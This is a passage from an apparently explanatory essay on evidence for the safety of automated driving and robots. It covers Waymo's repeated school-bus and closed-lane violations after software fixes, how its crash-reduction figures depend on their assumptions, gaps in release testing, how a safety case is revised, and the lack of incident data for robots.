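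The violations continued, and Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by late November. Five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software, since installation wasn't complete until 17 November, but that cannot explain what happened in January.

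On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, records that there was no crash and that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November correction concerned the priority given to not blocking other vehicles, so it could not have prevented this violation. A safety case for the driving software has to cover the people who advise it, with tests of how they perform, including when the picture is unclear and other traffic is passing the bus.

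Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had also collected new data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions" and was still reviewing it. Such recordings can help a network recognise an active bus signal, but they would help much less if the car recognises the signal and then decides it is in the way. The recall filing mentions no recordings made to develop the original correction.

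In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had been adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported violations came after the correction was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The Austin district reported 1.5 violations a week in 2025. At that rate, ten ordinary school weeks would produce about 15, so ten weeks with none would be very unlikely unless something had changed. The software, the remote assistance or how often the cars meet buses could have changed, and violations that nobody films don't lead to citations.

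### The crash record

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

The calculation is simple:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per million miles / human crashes per million miles)

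The human crash rate is hard to estimate. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving, the company's researchers took human crashes from police records and human mileage from government estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. They gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most, since a mile in a city centre is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. The paper compared driving on surface streets only, so its results were not evidence about freeways.

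People also fail to report many minor injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own. The researchers corrected for this using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the 82% figure includes this correction, removing it would lower the reduction to about 74%. That reduction would still be large, but a single assumption can change the estimate more than chance does.

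To see how much chance matters, suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would have had 1,080, and Waymo about 194. Random variation in a count of 194 would put the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison, since human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance at the average American rate.

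Outsiders have mostly supported the finding that the cars crash less. NPR cites analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims instead of police reports over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it wasn't independent, but insurance claims don't share the weaknesses of police records.

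The result depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. It is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries a city would avoid if Waymo replaced average driving, but showing that the software matches a sober, attentive driver in a modern car requires a stricter one. The fleet also received many software releases over those miles, so the fleet's average doesn't measure the safety of any single release.

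### How both records can be true

Thirteen of the closed-lane entries happened during the period of the crash analysis. If each had injured someone, Waymo's total in the example above would have risen from 194 to 207, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Because the reduction would change so little, it can't be used to argue that construction zones are safe.

An entry that ends without a crash doesn't change the figure. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But even if the 11 entries were independent, they would be consistent with a collision rate of up to 24% per entry.

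The average covers the whole fleet's driving, but a road worker needs to know how often the cars fail at closures. Calculating that rate requires a count of the closures the cars handled correctly, which Waymo has not published. Eleven entries in 10,000 closures would be a rate of about 0.1%, while eleven in 200 would be 5.5%.

Failures of this kind also come in groups because the cars run the same software. Five cars entered Phoenix construction zones on one day and seven entered Bay Area lanes on another. If one Waymo car misreads a sign, every car with the same release may misread it too, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence about the next driver. The shared software also makes repairs faster, if the repairs work.

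Road workers and schoolchildren are the kind of groups that Koopman wants to protect with separate limits. Waymo responded to the school-bus complaints partly by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. That rate is relevant to how dangerous the cars are overall, but it doesn't show that they wait for stopped school buses.

Two other recalls in 2026 also involved failure in a particular situation. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. The other November recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

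### What the release tests could have missed

The failures, the causes Waymo gave for them and the changes it made are public, but the contents of the tests before each release are not. In a separate inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA asked for every relevant test, with its measures, criteria and results. The answer to that request is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

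Several explanations are therefore possible. The tests may not have included closures like the ones the cars later entered. Or they may have included many, and the car passed because it rarely failed. If it failed at one closure in 1,000 on average, it would have a 74% chance of getting through a test of 300 without a failure. The simulated cones may have been easier to recognise than real ones. Or the reviewers may have seen failures and judged the remaining risk acceptable, which Waymo's process allows.

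The causes in the filings suggest that testing one requirement at a time can miss conflicts between requirements. With the school buses, the software prioritized not blocking traffic over waiting, and on the Bay Area freeway it may have prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a closed lane. Each priority is sensible by itself. Developers should search their logs for situations in which obeying one rule makes another harder to obey, and replay those. It is unknown whether Waymo already did this.

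### Revising the safety case

In-service monitoring provides evidence that no developer has before release, including evidence about situations nobody thought to test. To use it, the developer needs safety performance indicators like those UL 4600 requires. To check the claim that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed freeway lanes it meets, the developer has to count both the entries and the closures.

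The cars' logs are a poor source for either count, because when a car fails to recognise a closure, its log looks like that of an ordinary drive. For planned roadworks, the developer can compare the cars' recorded positions with the road authority's list of closures. For unplanned closures, it needs reports from police and road crews, or people to review a random sample of recordings. The Austin school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News, so it could count violations without relying on Waymo's software to detect them.

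When a failure appears, the developer first restricts the operating domain, which takes much less time than finding the cause. Waymo restricted its domain within a day in May. The developer then has to revise its claim about closed lanes. If the tests before release had supported that claim, the developer also has to revisit any other claims that rest on them, because the tests' coverage or realism is now in doubt.

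A problem that recurs after a repair also counts against the developer's method of checking repairs. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the April measures and after the June remedy, and passed school buses again after a correction that had been successfully validated. Further claims of successful validation should carry less weight until the company can explain what the earlier validation missed. These cases can't be used to estimate how often Waymo's repairs fail, because repairs that work attract little attention.

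Before returning to freeways, a developer could decide how many closures its cars must pass without entering one. About 3,000 separate closures with no entries would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars enter no more than 1 in 1,000. Seven cars passing the same cones on one night should count as one closure. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel, and these could supply the runs safely if it counts each avoidable takeover as a failure. At 50 separate closures a night, the tests would take two months, and any software release that changed how the cars respond to closures would restart the count.

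### Incident data on robots

The crash comparison is possible only because American regulators require reports on individual automated-driving crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage. Nothing comparable exists for robots and other machines with learned controllers. The United States has no equivalent public reporting system for robot makers, and the records that the EU Machinery Regulation will require are for the authorities.

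Researchers have had to search general accident records instead. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched the severe injuries that employers reported to the federal workplace safety agency from 2015 to 2022. They found 77 robot accidents, including 23 with mobile robots, which mostly caused leg fractures.

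These figures can help the warehouse developer with a hazard analysis, for example by showing that a robot is likely to strike people's legs. They can't provide a benchmark rate, because the 23 accidents might have happened over ten million hours of driving or a billion. The records also rarely identify the software version or whether a learned controller was in use, and they leave out all near misses and minor contacts like version A's four.

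A useful register would need to record injuries, operating hours, the kind of site, the software version and whether a safeguard intervened. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private, and a firm that reports carefully would look worse than one that doesn't. Until regulators or insurers require everyone to report in the same way, a robot maker can compare version B with its own earlier versions but cannot reliably tell whether any of them is safer than the rest of the industry.
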